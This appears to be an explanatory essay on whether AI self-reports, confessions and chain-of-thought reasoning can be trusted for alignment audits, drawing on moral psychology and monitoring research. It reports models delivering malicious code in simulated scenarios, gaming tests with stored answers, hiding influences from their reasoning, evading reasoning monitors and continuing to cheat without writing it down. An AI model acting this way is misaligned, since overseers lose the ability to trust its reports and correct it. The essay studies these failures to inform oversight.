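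In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anthropic's later models may be better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment.

### Training a model to admit misconduct

In 2025 OpenAI described a method that trains a model to write a confession after each answer, saying which instructions it should have followed and whether it did. Another model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

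Confessing is easier for a model than stating its values, because it can reread what it has just done. If it was supposed to write a working program but wrote one that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers, both the model and an outsider could find the evidence in the program. The method needs introspection only when the fault lies in why the model did something, such as choosing a weak argument because the user would like it. If the model has no access to that cause, the training can only teach it to guess. It may then confess to faults from its training examples, just as introspection adapters often make a model claim behaviours from the adapter's own training examples.

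A judge can't reward a confession accurately unless it can tell what the model did. During training, a model may earn the same rewards for admitting what it did wrong as for admitting only what the judge would catch. The two behaviors differ only on misconduct that the judge would miss, which is what developers most want to hear about. A model may also sincerely report no misconduct because it has concluded that its target is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

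### Training on written principles

Some developers write down rules and then train the model on them. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developers use these judgements for further training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written policy and reason about them before it answers.

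Neither method requires a model to discover an unstated rule in itself. But a model may be able to recite a policy and still act on something else it learned in training, just as Ryle's stupid chess player could recite every maxim of the game and still play badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they didn't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

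Training a model on written principles also makes it less informative for an auditor to ask which principles the model follows. A model trained on a document that says it values honesty will probably say the same, whether or not the training made it honest. Even if the answer is accurate, it may have come from the document. To find out whether a principle guides the model, researchers need cases where a likely alternative would lead to different behavior. For example, "tell the truth" and "say what the user will rate highly" lead to the same answer when the truth is welcome, so researchers can distinguish them only in cases where the truth is unwelcome.

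A model's learned values can also displace the task it was given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to give answers faithful to a source text. For one class of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an unfaithful answer. The reasoning looked responsible, and a monitor that hadn't seen the original instruction could not have known that the model had stopped following it.

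### Principles that people use but cannot state

The people who write these principles have a gap of their own. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, had 332 volunteers rate harmful choices on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, to test three principles:

- harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act;
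- harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect;
- harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

In one scenario, a man pulls a lever that drops someone in front of a moving boxcar, whose body slows it and saves five people further along the track. In another, he pulls a lever that saves the five by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, but also drops someone into its new path. One person dies and five live in both scenarios, but volunteers on average rated the first choice as less permissible. Ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs of scenarios, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

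The experimenters then showed volunteers, side by side, pairs of scenarios that the volunteers had rated as the principle predicted, and asked for a justification. The experimenters counted a justification as sufficient if it pointed to any difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings, even if it wasn't the expected difference.

| Justifications (percentage of those for each principle) | Acting | Touching | Intending |
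|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty or could not justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a mistake or invented facts | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Volunteers used the principle about intention, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, but mostly couldn't state it. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examined the principle in a companion web study. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some patterns of this kind are in place by early childhood.

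The low figure could be due to chance, though two results count against that. In five of the six pairs about intention, the average ratings differed by half a point or less. Some people may have rated the scenarios differently by chance and so had no principle to report, and those who said they had pressed the wrong button may have been right. But most of the pairs about touching had similarly small differences, and volunteers justified their ratings of those pairs almost twice as often. The differences between principles also remained when Cushman and colleagues took the size of the rating differences into account.

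The 81% figure for the action principle may overstate how many people had the principle in mind while judging. Someone who sees two scenarios side by side can spot the difference and work out a principle afterwards. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

A committee drafting principles for an AI system would probably include the difference between acting and failing to act, but could easily leave out the difference between a means and a side effect, even if all its members relied on it. There may not be a moral rule to write down. Cushman and Young (2011) proposed that these distinctions first affect people's ordinary judgements of who caused a harm and who intended it, and that moral verdicts follow from those judgements. If so, a model with a perfect list of moral principles could still disagree with people because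 it judged cause or intention differently.

### Learning from choices

Instead of relying on stated principles, developers can train a model on people's choices, such as which of two answers they think is better. A model trained this way could learn the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect even if nobody had put it into words. It could also learn to treat harm as worse when it involves touching the victim, a distinction many people reject once they notice they are making it. One volunteer judged a man who pushed someone more harshly than one who pulled a line, and wrote that this view was "hard to justify now". People's choices also reflect weaknesses that nobody would write into a constitution, such as a tendency to prefer answers that agree with them. Models trained on these choices tend to agree with their users.

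Choices also leave the rule uncertain, because many rules fit any set of choices. The rule the model learns is in its weights, where people can't read it and the model may not be able to report it. People can read, debate and correct written principles, but these contain only what their writers managed to put into words.

The two sources can correct each other. A committee could ask people who had no part in writing its draft to use it to predict the committee's verdicts on new cases. A wrong prediction would mean that the draft lacked a principle, that the people predicting misapplied the draft, or that the committee would withdraw its verdict on reflection. The committee would presumably add a principle for the missing distinction between means and side effects, but it might prefer to keep the draft and change its verdicts in the case of the distinction about touching.

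### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct. For this to work, the reasoning only has to include what led to the particular action, not a general rule.

To test whether a model's reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the earlier figures do not hold for reasoning models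 in general. The rate also depended on the hint, averaging 54% across models when the hint was a user's opinion and 36% when it relied on the model's tendency to be consistent. These figures are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

A monitor that reads only a model's final answers will miss much more of a hint's influence than one that reads its reasoning, though the reasoning can hide it too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. The study searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer, so 11.8% is probably too low an estimate of how often the reasoning hid the influence.

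Some researchers thought omissions were harmless in the cases that matter most. A model can answer an easy question without any reasoning, so the text it writes may be a justification added afterwards. But if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, they argued, the reasoning must contain what led to the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult medical diagnoses that a model got right less than 1% of the time without reasoning.

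They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. Suppose it is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers then depended on that fact, or 20%:

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

If the reasoning were complete, it should use the patient's sex in at least 20% of the correct answers. As with the students who named Tide after memorising "ocean–moon", the calculation can't show which answers the patient's sex influenced, but it gives a minimum share for the group.

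For the small model Qwen3 8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses of thyroid disease, and a fact about a thyroid medicine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned the influence of either. Bürger and colleagues then took reasoning the model had written without the fact and added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer. Adding it this late had just 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the medicine. The facts therefore seem to have acted mainly by steering the reasoning. The position of the stockings seems to have influenced shoppers in a similar way.

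The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion weights, and none of the behaviour was dangerous, so the results may not carry over to a large model that is planning something harmful. Bürger and colleagues also cite more encouraging results. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that monitoring was nearly perfect when a model had to reason in writing about what was being monitored, and Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reliably caught advanced models cheating on programming tasks. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring works when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to what the monitor is looking for. If they are right, monitors should catch an elaborate plan more easily than a slight bias.

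Models also leave things out of their reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision, so nobody could have predicted the decision from it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written working, correct it without writing the correction down, and reach the right answer.

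Complete reasoning may not be enough for a monitor either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing faithfulness and monitorability separately. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, and that may have helped cause the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

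### A reporter that says what people would believe

Even a model that reports something about its internal state may have learned to report the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. To do this well, it may have to track the diamond's location. The owners train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

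People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer themselves. On those cases, a reporter that translates the information in the predictor would do just as well as one that computes what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Reporter that translates | Reporter that simulates a person |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
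| A thief took it and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

The owners need the reporter in the third situation, but they can't train it there, because the picture misleads them too. Collecting more examples they can label does not help. The problem resembles Kripke's, since addition and quaddition also give the same answer for every sum anyone has tried.

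Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the translator. One idea was to prefer the simpler reporter. But the predictor may represent the world very differently from us, which would make translation complicated, perhaps more so than simulating a person. They could imagine cases where this and their other proposals failed. They didn't claim that such failures were likely, only that they knew of no method that was sure to work. They also restricted the problem to cases where it is clear what the predictor knows and how to say it in human terms, so a rule with no human description would be harder still.

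Asking a model about its values could fail in the same way. If people rate the model's descriptions of itself, it may learn to give descriptions they find believable, much as Nisbett and Bellows's observers gave plausible accounts of readers they had never met. Looking inside the model could help to show whether a description is accurate or only believable. If the model is reporting its internal state, its answer should change when researchers alter the part of that state that the behaviour depends on, even if everything a person could see stays the same.

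### Writing the rule out for people to judge

Another proposal is to avoid relying on rules that exist only in a model's weights. In 2021 Beth Barnes described a method called imitative generalisation, based on ideas of Christiano's. A computer searches for a written text, *z*, that helps people label examples correctly. The search looks for the text that maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

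The first term measures how plausible people find the text. The second adds up the probability that people who have read the text would give to the correct label *y* for each example *x*. People then use the best text to judge new cases, or a model imitates how they would use it.

Suppose the examples are photographs of skin, and doctors tend to put a ruler beside the growths that worry them. An ordinary network may learn that a ruler means cancer, and people may not notice until the network is given photographs from a clinic that doesn't use rulers. With imitative generalisation, "a ruler means cancer" would have to appear in the text. That claim would fit the examples, but people would find it implausible as a fact about cancer and could reject it.

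This method loses any knowledge that the network can use but that nobody can write down in a form people can apply. Mathews's trained subjects, for example, could not put everything they used into their instructions. If a written rule for skin cancer diagnosed fewer patients correctly than the network did, a hospital would have a strong reason to use the network instead.

Developers could let the text run to millions of pages and have AI assistants find and explain the relevant parts. People would then have to trust the assistants' explanations, which raises the same problem as the reporter in the vault.

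### Can training make these reports trustworthy?

In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long made an optimistic proposal for making models' self-reports more reliable, mainly with questions about consciousness and moral status in mind. They agreed that models' ordinary self-reports mean little, because models imitate human writing and developers train them in what to say about themselves. But researchers can check a model's answers to thousands of questions about itself. Perez and Long proposed training models on these questions and testing whether they become more accurate on new kinds of questions. Researchers would then look for answers that stay the same across contexts and wordings, and for supporting evidence inside the model.

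Some later results give reason for optimism. Plunkett and colleagues found that training models on accurate reports helped them report preferences they hadn't been trained to report. Atkinson and colleagues found that choosing and reporting shared more parts in models that reported well. Optimists can also point out that an imperfect report can be useful. An auditor with limited time gains from any account that does better than chance at suggesting where to look, provided that other tests follow.

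Sceptics reply that the training covers only questions people can check, while its purpose is to make answers believable when people can't check them, which is exactly when the translator and the simulator differ. Morris and Plunkett also worry about causal bypassing, in which a model could learn to describe itself accurately without its descriptions depending on the states they describe. Consistency is little evidence of accuracy, since the 25 models in Contreras's study gave stable accounts of themselves that hardly matched their behaviour.

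Evidence from inside the model would be the best reply to the sceptics, but so far researchers have obtained it mostly for simple preferences and single answers. A poor report can also do harm, because an auditor who gets a reassuring answer may stop looking.

Both sides also need to know whether an inaccurate report comes from inability or concealment, because the remedies differ. A model that can't tell what influenced its answer may need different training or easier questions. If it is concealing the influence, developers have to change what it gains from concealment. When a model's reasoning mentions a hint that its answer leaves out, inability is unlikely to be the explanation, though the model may have just kept its answer short. Qwen3's inaccurate reports about its diagnoses look more like inability. Training might have discouraged it from saying that a patient's sex had affected its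 judgement, but it is hard to see why the model would hide the role of a thyroid medicine.

Models can conceal their reasoning when told to. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, based largely on tests that instructed it to. These results don't establish that the model tends to do so, and OpenAI found that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that audits need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

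If developers mistake a model's inability to detect the causes of its behaviour for concealment, and penalise it for leaving them out, it may learn to name whichever causes the judge expects. Developers also risk teaching a model to conceal if they penalise it for what its reasoning reveals. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained in this way could keep cheating but stop writing about it.
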